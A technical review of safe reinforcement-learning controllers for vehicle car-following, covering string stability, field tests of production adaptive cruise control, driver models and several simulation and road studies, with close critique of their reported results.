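In real traffic, other vehicles can cut in. This happened so often in the OpenACC motorway tests that drivers switched their cruise control to its shortest following distance. If a 4.5 m car moved into the middle of a 39 m gap, it would leave about 17 m in front of it and 17 m behind. A cut-in can therefore suddenly put the following car outside the safe set, whatever its controller does. Guaranteeing that the car never leaves the safe set in such traffic requires assumptions about which vehicles may cut in and when.

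The chain's road is flat. A 5% slope changes a car's acceleration by about 0.5 m/s², which a filter with a learned model could detect as an error in the nominal model. Driving down that slope would increase the safe distance in the RSS example from 39 m to about 43 m, so on a dry road the slope matters much less than the response time.

### When a small slowdown grows

The most important omission is a driver who reacts to the controlled car. Without one, the chain cannot show whether the learner makes traffic smoother or rougher for the cars behind it.

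Engineers describe this effect with string stability. A line of cars is string stable if a speed disturbance does not grow as it passes back from car to car. To test for it, suppose the speed of one car swings gently up and down at a frequency $\omega$. The car behind it swings at the same frequency, and $|\Gamma(i\omega)|$ is the size of its swing divided by that of the car ahead. String stability requires

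$$|\Gamma(i\omega)| \le 1 \quad \text{for every } \omega.$$

If the ratio is 1.1 at some frequency, the swing nearly doubles after seven cars.

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, used a simple model of cruise control for this kind of test. In it, a car with a gap $x$ to the car ahead accelerates at

$$\dot v = k_1\,(x - \eta - t_h v) + k_2\,(v_{ahead} - v),$$

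where $\eta$ is the gap at a standstill, $t_h$ is the time headway the system aims for, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are its gains on the gap and on the difference in speed. They also included a delay in the measurements of the gap and the other car's speed. Without the delay, the ratio of the swings is

$$\Gamma(i\omega) = \frac{k_1 + i k_2\omega}{k_1 - \omega^2 + i(k_1t_h+k_2)\omega},$$

and requiring its size to be at most 1 at every frequency gives

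$$k_1 t_h^2 + 2k_2 t_h \ge 2.$$

A longer headway or a stronger reaction to speed differences makes the condition easier to meet. One of the tested cars had $k_1 = 0.052$, $k_2 = 0.338$ and a headway of 0.82 seconds at its shortest setting, which makes the left side only 0.59. With the same gains, the car would need a headway of about 2.5 seconds to be string stable. Measurement delay makes the condition harder to meet.

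On the chain, the ratio between cars 4 and 5 has no useful meaning, because car 5 follows car 3. A researcher could compare the speed swings of cars 3 and 4 instead, but the result would reflect the traffic more than the controller. Suppose cars 3 and 5 stay 12 m apart while their speeds swing by 5 m/s either way over a 31-second cycle. With a minimum gap of 2 m, the controlled car can drift at most 4 m either way from the midpoint, so its speed swing must be between about 4.2 and 5.8 m/s. Any policy that avoids violations would get a ratio close to 1, including one that would amplify disturbances badly on an open road.

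### Tests of production cruise control

Gunter and colleagues tested seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles. Each car used adaptive cruise control to follow a lead car that held steady speeds, alternated between two speeds or slowed briefly. The researchers fitted their model to part of the data and checked it against the rest. All seven cars were string unstable at both their shortest and longest following settings. The fitted values put the left side of the simplified condition above between 0.30 and 0.90, well below the required 2.

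They then put seven cars of the same model in a line behind a lead vehicle travelling at 50 mph. The lead vehicle slowed by 6 mph. Each car slowed more than the one ahead, and the last slowed by 25 mph, at which point its cruise control switched off and the driver took over. The slowdown grew by an average of about 23% per car. The fitted model had predicted a slowdown of only 21 mph for the last car, so it underestimated the instability.

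A car that amplified a slowdown this much would break the rules on the chain. In the earlier example, a swing 23% larger than the neighbours' would make the controlled car drift more than 5 m either way, and it has only 4 m. Because the chain leaves no space for this fault, a policy's success there doesn't show that it would avoid the same fault with 40 m in front of it.

In an earlier paper, *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) fitted the same type of model to a 2015 electric car. The model was string unstable, but in simulation moderately long lines of these cars still damped some disturbances. Whether a disturbance grows depends on its frequency as well as on the car.

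The OpenACC database is broader, covering 11 cruise control systems from many manufacturers, tested in 2018 and 2019 on Italian motorways and a Swedish test track. At the shortest setting, the most common headways were between 0.9 and 1.5 seconds, which is 27 to 45 m at 30 m/s. The RSS example of 39 m falls within this range. The longest setting, reported for four cars, gave headways of 2.5 to 3.5 seconds.

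The systems responded slowly. Makridis and colleagues estimated response times of 1.6 to 2.7 seconds, measured as the delay at which a car's acceleration best matched the earlier difference in speed between it and the car ahead. With a response time of 2 seconds, the RSS formula would require 104 m in the earlier example. The cars were not necessarily following dangerously, because the estimates are for ordinary driving and a separate automatic braking system takes over in an emergency. Gunter and colleagues fitted shorter delays, between 0.15 and 0.99 seconds, but they measured something slightly different, and their fitting procedure did not allow delays above 1 second. Several of the fitted values lie just below that limit, so a longer delay might have fitted those cars better.

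Disturbances grew towards the back of the line on the track, as they did on the motorway. In one example, the shortest time-to-collision fell from car to car and reached 4 seconds at the last one. That is well above the 1.5 seconds often used as a sign of danger, but Makridis and colleagues expect that a longer line could have become risky even after a mild slowdown at the front.

Human drivers in the OpenACC tests absorbed disturbances, apparently because they could see further ahead and anticipate. But in the truck study that inspired the chain, He and colleagues recorded six human drivers amplifying a slowdown. Both groups were small, so neither result shows how people in general compare with cruise control.

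The tests are also relevant to fuel use, which the 2019 chain was designed to reduce. On one route, cars in the middle of a five-car line needed 2.7% to 20.5% more energy at the wheels with cruise control than with human drivers. The human run went south and the cruise control run went north, so slopes and traffic may account for part of the difference. If they don't, keeping a fixed headway used extra energy that a controller with better anticipation could save.

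All of these cars are now at least seven years old, and newer systems may behave differently. Recent research still uses the same recordings. *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (2026) uses OpenACC to compare electric and combustion cars under cruise control. It uses OpenACC rather than the seven-car study's database because the latter has no fully electric cars and covers a narrower range of driving conditions.

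### How drivers accelerate

The scripted drivers on the chain are also unlike the simulated drivers that traffic researchers use. A common choice is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), in which a driver accelerates towards a desired speed on an open road and eases off or brakes as the gap becomes too small:

$$\dot v = a\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4 - \left(\frac{x^*}{x}\right)^2\right], \qquad x^* = x_0 + vT + \frac{v\,(v - v_{ahead})}{2\sqrt{ab}}.$$

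Here $v_0$ is the desired speed, $x$ is the gap, $x_0$ is the smallest gap, $T$ is the desired headway, $a$ is the maximum acceleration and $b$ is a comfortable braking rate. The last term of $x^*$ increases the desired gap when a driver is closing in on another car.

The table compares this model with cars 2 and 3 of the 2019 chain when both the driver and the car ahead travel at 20 m/s. The IDM driver has a desired speed of 30 m/s, a headway of 1 second, a smallest gap of 2 m and a maximum acceleration of 1 m/s².

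| Gap (m) | IDM driver (m/s²) | Chain driver (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | +0.6 | +40 |
| 25 | 0.0 | +40 |
| 12 | −2.6 | +40 |
| 4 | −29 | −40 |
| 2 | −120 | 0 |

The IDM also outputs impossibly hard braking at very small gaps. But an IDM driver would start slowing down gently at a gap of 25 m, while the chain driver accelerates hard until the gap is 6 m.

Even the IDM with random noise differs from recorded traffic. *CARL* (Poudel, Li and Li, 2024) compared it with data from I-24 MOTION, a system that records vehicles on a motorway in Tennessee. The comparison used cars that had followed another car in the same lane for at least 5 seconds, and excluded very slow traffic and gaps of 124 m or more. The resulting 172,000 momentary accelerations included rare values as high as 3 m/s² in either direction, while the simulated drivers mostly stayed within 0.5 m/s².

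The paper reports a 24% discrepancy between the simulation and the recordings in the share of accelerations between −0.5 and +0.5 m/s². This is not an average error in acceleration or position, or the share of drivers the model gets wrong. The paper doesn't specify whether the difference is in percentage points or relative to one of the shares. If 90% of simulated accelerations were in that range, the recorded share would be 66% if the difference is in percentage points and about 68% if it is relative to the simulated share, so the ambiguity would make little difference in that case.

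The figure is weak evidence against the IDM itself, because Poudel and colleagues took the model's settings from a textbook instead of fitting them to that road. Fitting them might have reduced the difference, though Poudel and colleagues argue that even well-fitted models miss some of the variety in real driving. The comparison also does not apply to the chain, which has the opposite problem. Its drivers routinely command accelerations more than ten times as strong as the rare extremes in the recordings.

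Changing the drivers can change which controller looks best. Poudel and colleagues tested controllers for one car on a simulated ring road with 22 cars, where IDM drivers produce stop-and-go waves. When smoothing ordinary IDM traffic, an existing learned controller achieved an average speed of 4.88 m/s and their new efficiency controller 4.37 m/s. They then added sudden accelerations and braking, modelled on the recordings, to the human-driven cars. The existing controller's average speed fell to 3.35 m/s, below the new controller's 3.95 m/s.

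The added disturbances only approximated real driving. At gaps above 5 m, the program drew their strength uniformly between −3 and +3 m/s², although strong accelerations were rarer than mild ones in the data. The same researchers designed the test and the winning controller. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a ranking on the chain would stay the same with different drivers.

### What the simplifications are good for

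Researchers built the chain to compare algorithms under known equations, and it can be useful for this without resembling motorway traffic. The known model error and replayable traffic both help with the comparison. Exact measurements rule out sensor error, which makes it easier to trace a violation to the filter or its model. More realistic traffic would make such checks harder.

But this defence doesn't apply to the brakes. Simple filters fail when braking is limited, as Ames and colleagues found in their first cruise control run and as happened with the one-step filters in the 2026 study of connected vehicles. Brakes that are ten times too strong hide differences between algorithms that the chain could otherwise reveal. Having drivers brake less as they get closer doesn't help the comparison either, because a sensible formula would be just as easy to compute.

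However, the braking distances and the driver formulas would have to change together with the limit. Suppose a scripted car without drag, with braking limited to 8 m/s², approaches at 30 m/s behind one doing 20 m/s. It needs a gap of 6.25 m to match the other car's speed, but it starts braking at 6 m, so it crashes. The filter's gains would also be a problem. An earlier example needed barrier gains of about 4 to cope with the sudden braking of car 3, but with a margin of 4.5 m and the same 8 m/s² limit, a car approaching as fast as the filter allows can obey it only if the gains are at most 1.3.

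Most of the omissions need only new parameters or a few extra lines of code. Others change what the learner has to do, so they need a different task:

| Missing from the chain | What would add it | Still the same task? |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic braking | A limit near 8 m/s², with longer braking distances for the scripted cars | Yes |
| Realistic following distance | A minimum headway or the RSS distance | Yes |
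| Car length | Gaps measured from bumper to bumper | Yes |
| Sensible scripted drivers | The IDM, with car 5 still following car 3 | Yes |
| Sensor errors and lost messages | Random errors, and old values when a message fails | Yes |
| Actuator delay | A queue of commands that the car has not yet carried out | Yes |
| Road grade | An extra acceleration that depends on position | Yes |
| Drivers who react to the controlled car | Car 5 following car 4 | No |
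| String stability | Several reacting cars behind the controlled one | No |
| Cut-ins | A second lane and drivers who change lanes | No |

A headway rule would simplify the filter. The front margin would be $h = s_3 - s_4 - Tv_4$, which includes the controlled car's speed, so acceleration would affect its first derivative. This would lower the relative degree from 2 to 1, and the front gap would no longer need a cascaded barrier. The margin would still be linear, which suits the method of Cheng and colleagues. The RSS distance contains squared speeds, so it would need a method that handles nonlinear margins, such as that of Emam and colleagues.

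A delay requires more care. With steps of 0.02 seconds and a delay of half a second, 25 commands are always on their way to the brakes or engine. The learner has to observe these commands to determine whether it has already braked enough. The filter also has to predict half a second ahead, and car 3 may do something unexpected in that time.

Making car 5 react requires only a small change to its formula, but it would change the task considerably. The traffic would no longer be the same for every policy, so the offline optimum would have to account for car 5's responses. The learner could also reduce its own control effort by increasing car 5's, for example by slowing down late so that car 5 has to brake hard. The current reward would not penalise this, so the score would have to include the control effort of the cars behind.

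## What happens in richer simulations, on hardware and on the road?

Several research groups have trained car-following controllers in traffic that reacts to them, behind cars that replay recorded driving, and in simulators with traffic lights or several lanes. Each of these tests removes some of the chain's simplifications, but the controlled car is still simulated. Open-road tests use learned controllers in real cars, but they measure traffic flow better than crash risk.

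### Drivers who react to the learned car

Zhou, Yan and Yang (2024), in *Enhancing System-Level Safety in Mixed-Autonomy Platoon via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, simulated five cars in one lane. The third car is automated, and the two behind it react to its driving. The simulated human drivers follow the optimal velocity model, in which each driver has a target speed $V(x)$ that rises with the gap $x$:

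$$\dot v = 0.6\,(V(x)-v) + 0.9\,(v_{ahead}-v).$$

The target speed is zero at gaps up to 5 m and reaches its maximum at 35 m. In steady traffic, the cars travel 20 m apart at 15 m/s, a time headway of 1.3 seconds. Unlike the chain's drivers, these drivers brake harder as they get closer to the car ahead. For a driver at 15 m/s behind a car at the same speed, the printed formula gives braking of 4.5 m/s² at a gap of 15 m and 7.8 m/s² at 10 m.

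The reward penalises the automated car and both followers for driving at a different speed from the car ahead of the automated one. The learner therefore loses points for passing a disturbance backwards, which is impossible on the chain. It also loses points for a time-to-collision below 4 seconds and for a headway of 2.5 seconds or more. The reward has no term for control effort.

A PPO policy proposes the acceleration, and a filter corrects it. The filter's front condition requires a headway of at least 0.3 seconds, or 4.5 m at 15 m/s. Zhou and colleagues want the followers to keep this headway too, but the automated car can influence them only through the gaps they see. The first follower's headway has a relative degree of 2, and the second's has a relative degree of 3.

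They avoid the extra derivatives by imposing the stricter condition that each follower have at least as much margin as the automated car. The followers' margins are then positive whenever the automated car's is. The automated car's speed appears directly in this condition, so the relative degree is 1.

The condition makes the automated car give up space in front when the car behind gets too close. Suppose the automated car and its neighbours all travel at 15 m/s, with a 20 m gap in front and a 10 m gap behind, and the follower is accelerating at 1 m/s². The front margin is 15.5 m and the follower's is 5.5 m. With the initial gain of 1, the condition as printed requires the automated car to accelerate at 34 m/s². But its slack variable has a penalty weight of only 1, compared with the $10^{12}$ that Cheng and colleagues suggest for theirs. If the policy's proposed acceleration is zero and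 the filter is applied only to this follower, the filtered acceleration is about 2.8 m/s², which helps the follower but does not guarantee its safety.

The front condition has no slack, so another constraint keeps it within the automated car's braking ability. As printed, this constraint limits the car's closing speed to 0.3 seconds times its maximum braking rate, or 1.5 m/s for a car that can brake at 5 m/s². At that limit, the automated car has to brake at least as hard as the car ahead, so the guarantee fails if the car ahead has stronger brakes.

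The program predicts the other drivers by fitting a linear formula to each one's observed acceleration and adding a small neural network for what the formula misses. For one follower, the mean squared error was 0.0019, against 0.0024 for recursive least squares, a standard fitting method. If these figures are in units of squared acceleration, the typical errors are 0.044 and 0.049 m/s², so both methods were accurate in the mild driving that Zhou and colleagues plotted.

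The tests used emergencies that were absent from the policy's training. In one, a car ahead braked at 4 m/s² for 2.5 seconds. The PPO policy hit that car without the filter but not with it. The ordinary driver model also avoided a crash, so the filter corrected a fault that learning had introduced. Over a range of braking rates and durations, the set of emergencies in which the automated car avoided a crash was almost 60% larger with the filter.

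In another test, a driver behind the automated car accelerated at 1 m/s² for 4 seconds and held the higher speed for 4 more. If the automated car keeps a steady 15 m/s, this driver closes a 20 m gap in 7 seconds. The automated car can prevent the collision by moving closer to the car ahead, because the gaps in front of and behind it total 40 m and the driver's mistake takes up only 24 m. Both filtered policies prevented it, with or without a learned driver model. When the last car in the line made the same mistake, only the policy with the learned model avoided a collision.

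These are single cases, and the drivers in the tests followed the same model as in training. They do show a benefit that the chain can't measure, because there the controlled car can move away from car 5 but can't make car 5 drive more safely.

### Following recorded cars

In tests with recorded traffic, the program replays the path of a real lead car, and the learner takes the place of the driver who followed it. The lead car still does not react to the learner. The task resembles the front half of the chain, except that a recording replaces car 3's formula and no car follows the learner.

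In *Dynamic Car-Following Model with Jerk Suppression for Highway Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Ma and Lai (2024) trained DDPG policies on 70% of 1,341 car-following episodes from NGSIM, a US government collection of recorded traffic. They tested the policies on the remaining 30% and on 1,881 events, each 15 seconds long, from HighD, a set of drone recordings of German roads.

Their baseline was a 2020 method by Zhu and colleagues. Its reward combines time-to-collision, headway and jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes. It also has an emergency rule that makes the car brake whenever the gap falls below

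$$v + \frac{v^2}{6}$$

metres, with $v$ in m/s. At 20 m/s, this is 87 m. The baseline's headway was 1.24 seconds, or about 25 m at that speed, so under the printed rule the car would have been braking almost all the time. The rule in the experiments was presumably different or inactive.

Liu and colleagues replaced the time-to-collision term with one that depends on stopping distance. It penalises the car for closing in so fast that it could not match the lead car's speed within the gap by braking at 3 m/s². They also tried limiting the car's acceleration to reduce jerk. The collision figures are averages per trained model:

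| Method | Collisions on held-out NGSIM data | Collisions on HighD | Share of HighD events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 15 | 0.8% |
| New safety term | 0 | 8.5 | 0.45% |
| New safety term and jerk limit | 0 | 43.25 | 2.3% |

On new NGSIM events from the same road, adding the jerk limit to the new safety term lowered jerk from 0.63 to 0.57 m/s³ and slightly shortened the headway, without any collisions. On HighD, which covers other roads, the combined method had five times as many collisions as the safety term alone. Liu and colleagues call the increase slight and suggest that the limit slows the car's response in emergencies.

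The evidence for the new safety term is weaker than it looks in the table. According to the printed formulas, the old term applies when the closing speed exceeds $x/4$ and the new one when it exceeds $\sqrt{6x}$, where $x$ is the gap in metres. At a gap of 20 m, those thresholds are 5 m/s and 11 m/s. At any gap below 96 m, the new term penalises only situations that the old one already did. It also gives no penalty when a car follows 1 m behind another at the same speed, a weakness that Liu and colleagues criticise in time-to-collision.

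The size of the new term's penalty may still help, but chance could also explain some of the difference. Liu and colleagues trained five models per method, but the averages of 8.5 and 43.25 seem to come from only four, because five whole numbers cannot have either average.

Another test stretched the speed variations of the recorded NGSIM lead cars. With a range 50% wider than the original, the worst average was 2.4 collisions for the baseline and zero for the new term. With a range 90% wider, the worst averages were 47.2 and 46.0, respectively. The fastest lead car at that setting reached 47 m/s, or about 170 km/h, so this result is weak evidence about ordinary traffic.

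FollowNet, a 2023 benchmark that combines car-following recordings from several datasets, tested the baseline, Zhu's method, more broadly. According to Liu and colleagues, FollowNet found that the method drove uncomfortably on several datasets. On some of them it also took high risks without colliding, so its collision count would not have shown those risks.

### Ten cars and four traffic lights

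In *Platoon-Centric Green Light Optimal Speed Advisory Using Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) came closer to separating the effect of a filter from the effect of learning. They simulated ten electric cars on a road with four traffic lights. Two to eight were automated, and the rest followed the Intelligent Driver Model. The automated cars used the timing of the lights to try to reach each one while it was green.

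Their filter uses the same kind of barrier condition for traffic lights as for cars. Suppose a car is 100 m from a light that turns green in 8 seconds and red again 10 seconds later. To arrive on green at a steady speed, the car must drive at between 5.6 and 12.5 m/s. The filter also requires the car to arrive some time before the light turns red.

For following other cars, the required gap is

$$2 + 1.8\,v + \frac{c^2}{2b}$$

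metres plus the car's length, where $c$ is the closing speed and $b$ is the maximum braking rate of 4 m/s². The last term applies only when the car is closing in. A car that follows another at a steady 15 m/s needs 29 m of clear road, so this is a far more cautious rule than any on the chain.

The table gives the results with two automated cars out of ten. In the disturbed runs, the car ahead of an automated car suddenly braked at 4 m/s², and the automated cars used start times for the red lights that were 2 seconds too late. Energy savings are from the undisturbed runs and are relative to ten human drivers.

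| Controller | Safety method | Collisions, undisturbed | Collisions, disturbed | Red lights run, disturbed | Energy saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver model only | none added | 0 | 19 | 19 | – |
| Simple feedback controller | barrier conditions | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.6% |
| Trajectory planner | planned path | 0 | 18 | 17 | 13.3% |
| Learned | penalty in the reward | 6 | 19 | 17 | 12.5% |
| Learned | limit on present speed | 0 | 13 | 7 | 11.1% |
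| Learned, own energy use only | barrier conditions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17.0% |
| Learned, energy use of followers too | barrier conditions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 22.3% |

The simple feedback controller had no collisions without any learning, so a filter with these conditions was enough for safety in this test. Learning accounts for the energy savings, which the feedback controller did not achieve. But the trajectory planner saved energy without learning, so a fair estimate of what learning adds would compare the learned controller with a planner that has the same filter.

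Most of the methods appeared equally safe in undisturbed runs. The learned controller with a limit on its current speed looked as safe as the filtered controllers until a car in front braked unexpectedly. The learned controller with only a safety penalty used 12.5% less energy but crashed even in normal traffic, so low energy use does not indicate that a controller is safe.

Including the followers' energy in the reward also made the filtered controller more efficient, raising its savings from 17.0% to 22.3%. On the chain, where no follower reacts, this would have no effect. The savings increased to 26.5% with eight automated cars. In a separate comparison with 40% of the cars automated, savings fell from 33.0% in a line of four cars to 22.2% in a line of fourteen.

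Each zero comes from five random test runs, so the failure rate could still be as high as 45% per run at 95% confidence. The braking in the disturbed runs was no harder than the automated cars' own maximum, so the test did not cover a lead car with better brakes.

The barrier condition printed by Yang and colleagues also leaves out a term with the acceleration of the car ahead, which appears when the required gap is differentiated. If an automated car is closing at 5 m/s and the car ahead is braking at 4 m/s², the omission raises the permitted acceleration by about 1.6 m/s² when caution matters most. The long required headway probably left enough room to absorb the error.

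The human driver model also ran five red lights in the undisturbed runs, although it is supposed to stop at the line as if behind another car. Some of the unsafe behaviour in the comparison may therefore come from how the simulation models human drivers at traffic lights.

### Changing lanes

In *SECRM-2D* (Shi, Smirnov and colleagues, 2024), the learner also changes lanes. The study used SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator, with one road in a loop and another that follows the real layout of a motorway interchange near Toronto but carries artificial traffic.

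The safety rule resembles the RSS distance, with a gap of at least $\epsilon$ metres left after both cars have stopped. At a steady speed $v$, the required gap is

$$vr + \frac{v^2}{2b} - \frac{v^2}{2b_{ahead}} + \epsilon,$$

where $r$ is the reaction time and $b$ and $b_{ahead}$ are the two cars' maximum braking rates. From this rule the program calculates the highest acceleration that is safe at each step.

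Shi and colleagues rescale the policy's output so that its full range covers only the permitted accelerations, whereas a filter would clip any proposal above the highest safe acceleration. Suppose the car can brake at up to 3 m/s² and the highest safe acceleration is +1 m/s². The policy's largest output then gives +1, its middle output gives −1 and its smallest gives −3. If the highest safe acceleration falls to −1, the same outputs give −1, −2 and −3.

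Different outputs therefore produce different accelerations as long as more than one acceleration is permitted. This avoids the action aliasing of a clipping filter, where outputs of +1 and +50 produce the same acceleration. However, the same output produces different accelerations in different states, so the policy has to learn how the permitted range changes.

The table gives crash rates for four of the tests. Gipps is a driver model from 1981 that always drives at the highest speed the safety rule allows. The PPO controller is an earlier learned method with a collision penalty.

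| Controller | Loop, normal traffic | Loop, emergency braking | Motorway, overtaking in dense traffic | Motorway, emergency braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model with a lane-change rule | 0% | 0% | 13% | 6% |
| Gipps with a lane-change rule | 0% | 0% | 14% | 12% |
| PPO with a penalty | 3% | 21% | 23% | 24% |
| SECRM-2D | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Neither SECRM-2D nor the two driver models crashed on the loop, so this result shows only that SECRM-2D's learned policy was no worse than the driver models at avoiding crashes. The PPO controller did worse, especially in emergency braking. SECRM-2D was more comfortable than Gipps on the loop, with an average jerk of 0.86 m/s³ against 1.39 m/s³ at nearly the same speed.

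The motorway results look stronger but are harder to interpret. Gipps uses the same safe-speed formula as SECRM-2D, yet it crashed in 12% of emergency braking tests, where changing lanes could not help. The formula alone cannot explain the difference between their results. The controllers may have used different reaction times or braking rates, or Gipps may have started some tests from an unsafe gap.

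The results of a further test, merging from a slip road, are not reliable enough to use. Of the 16 figures for the four baselines, 15 are identical to those for overtaking in dense traffic, including speeds to two decimal places. This is much more likely to be a copying error than a coincidence.

Shi and colleagues state that SECRM-2D avoids all crashes when it has accurate reaction times and braking rates for the surrounding vehicles. The condition matters a great deal, because the required gap at 30 m/s varies widely:

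| Assumptions, with a 2 m gap after stopping | Required gap |
|---|---|
| Reaction time of 0.1 seconds, equal brakes | 5 m |
| Reaction time of 0.1 seconds, own car brakes at 6 m/s² and the car ahead at 8 m/s² | 24 m |
| Reaction time of 1 second, equal brakes | 32 m |

The simulations gave the learned car a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, or one time step. A real car programmed to assume that reaction time and brakes as strong as those of the car ahead would follow 5 m behind it at motorway speed. If its brakes were slightly weaker, it could not stop in time. SECRM-2D has much more realistic braking than the chain, but its guarantee still depends on numbers that a simulator supplies and a real car has to estimate.

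### A driving simulator with a person in it

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) ran their tests on a moving virtual-reality platform that can include a human driver. The platform is real hardware, but the cars and the road are simulated in CARLA, a driving simulator with detailed vehicle dynamics.

The learner chooses to speed up, hold its speed, slow down or change lanes. A safety check based on stopping distances first removes some of these options. If the car is too close to its neighbours in its own lane, the remaining actions are:

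| Which neighbour is too close? | Actions left |
|---|---|
| Car ahead only, other lane clear | slow down, change lanes |
| Car behind only, other lane clear | speed up, hold speed, change lanes |
| Both, other lane clear | change lanes |
| Both, other lane blocked | hold speed |

When the cars ahead and behind are both too close, a filter on the chain may have no solution. If there is a second lane, the car can often move into it. When it can't, the check allows only a constant speed, even if the car is closing in on the one ahead. At a gap of 10 m and a closing speed of 5 m/s, holding that speed leads to contact in 2 seconds unless the car ahead speeds up. The printed table lists this action as safe, although it is only a compromise.

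The method trains up to eleven neural networks, each restricted to a different set of actions. If the first network picks a forbidden action, a network without that option chooses instead. The program stores the executed action in the memory of the network that chose it, so it does not credit the outcome to an action the car never took.

Yan and colleagues report substantially better safety and efficiency than with their baselines in random two-lane traffic. Their simulation adds realistic vehicle dynamics and allows for human behaviour, but it does not model how a car senses others. The program reads the exact positions and speeds of all vehicles from the simulator, and the only simulated sensor detects collisions. The results therefore do not reflect the effects of a one-metre measurement error or a message that arrives half a second late.

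In their work on emergency steering, Jiang and colleagues used recordings from a real car, which reflected its tyres and handling. But the learned policies ran only in simulation and never controlled the car's actuators.

### Learned controllers on open roads

In 2022, the CIRCLES consortium tested a learned cruise controller on the road near Nashville, using 100 vehicles. Unlike every simulation in this section, the test had real drivers following the automated cars and responding in their own way.

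Road tests can measure some of these responses quickly. With a line of only seven cars, Gunter and colleagues saw production cruise control amplify a mild slowdown. The same experiment with a learned controller would show whether it damps slowdowns in the traffic behind it. Road tests can also measure fuel use over modest distances if the runs being compared cover the same road in similar traffic.

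Crash risk takes much longer to measure. Suppose 100 cars each drive 200 miles a day for five days, or 100,000 miles in total. The fleet would have an 82% chance of finishing without a crash at the human rate from the earlier example, one crash every 500,000 miles, and a 55% chance at three times that rate.

A road test also usually measures more than the learned policy. If a separate system limits the policy's commands or brakes in emergencies, a clean record reflects both the policy and that system. To judge the policy itself, researchers would need to record how often the system intervened, just as they should record a filter's corrections on the chain. They would also need to record when a human driver took over before a dangerous moment, because this affects the record in the same way.

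The results on the five-car chain described earlier all come from simulation. A policy trained on the 2019 version would need retraining with realistic brakes before it could drive a real car. Even then, its first road test would include delays, sensor errors and a driver behind who reacts to the car, so a failure would be hard to trace to any one of them. Adding these features to the simulation one at a time would make the causes easier to separate.
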